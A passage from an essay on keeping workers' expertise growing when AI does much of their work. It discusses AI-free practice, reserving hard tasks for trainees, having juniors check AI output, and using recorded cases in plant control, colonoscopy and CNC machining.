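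Employers also have to make sure that people don't use AI during AI-free practice. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 percent still did after more explicit instructions. The problem went away only when the researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Checking is easier in a control room, where everyone can see whether the controller is on.

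*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests that early-career researchers do the parts of a project that build skill, such as choosing methods and interpreting results, without AI until they can perform and assess them alone. They would then expand their use of AI. The proposal is based on reasoning and has not been tested, but it is consistent with the programming experiment, and BASF's training centre moved apprentices from glass columns to control panels in much the same order.

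### Keeping some tasks for trainees

Beane argues that, in addition to exercises without AI, trainees need real work near the limit of their ability, in which they can make mistakes and recover from them. This is harder to arrange than exercises because the firm has to accept slower or worse work than the AI would produce.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a firm up to 2035 to estimate the trade-off between training juniors and maintaining the quality of work. When juniors spend most of their time on work that AI can do, new experts form at only 36 percent of the original rate. If the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't yet do, and makes them do it unaided, the rate rises to 59 percent, but 4 percent of the firm's work falls visibly short in quality every year. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and don't come from a real firm. The pattern is believable,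 though. Quality suffers immediately and every year, while the benefit arrives when today's juniors would have become seniors, and by then the manager who accepted the lower quality may have left.

Another option is to make checking the AI the junior job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines such a career for call centres. Beginners handle the calls that an AI voice agent passes on, then evaluate the agent's work, and eventually supervise operations. They practise on the AI's output instead of on ordinary calls. The study leaves open whether firms will invest in such careers or hire fewer juniors.

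The plan could work if beginners correct the AI's mistakes themselves. It would probably fail if they asked another AI to do it, as the lowest-scoring programmers in the Trio experiment did. It also puts the least experienced people in the position where experience protects most, so someone senior would have to check a sample of their decisions for a long time.

### More cases in less time

AI could also speed up learning by giving people more cases than their job would. Suppose a plant has four serious upsets a year and five operators take turns at the controls around the clock. Each operator would face fewer than one upset a year on average. If the firm recorded every upset and used AI to help vary them, each operator could work through 20 a year. Beane similarly wants searchable collections of annotated recordings. Trainees in robotic surgery had already begun to make their own, partly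 because they learned from sorting the recordings.

Watching the AI find the answer is much less useful for learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 651 colonoscopies while the AI pointed out polyps. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate without the AI was no better than at the start. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. But if having polyps pointed out taught doctors to spot them, these doctors should have learned a good deal.

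In *Do Not Let AI Erase CNC Apprenticeships*, an opinion piece in *American Machinist*, Tsipursky (2026) urges machine shops to distinguish between automating beginners' tasks and eliminating beginners' jobs. Tsipursky argues that shops should use AI to expose less experienced operators to real machining judgement sooner, so that the industry has the experience it will need in a few years.

Learning by judging AI output suits CNC machining better than most work, because an apprentice can check the result herself. Software could write five programs for the same part, and she could predict which would leave a poor surface or wear out the tool, then cut the part and measure it. In a week she might compare more programs than an apprentice in 1990 wrote in a month. But she would not get the practice of working out why her own program failed, which seems to be where the programmers who worked without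 AI learned most. A shop could have her write some programs from scratch, run them at low speed on cheap material, and find her own mistakes before a person or software points them out.
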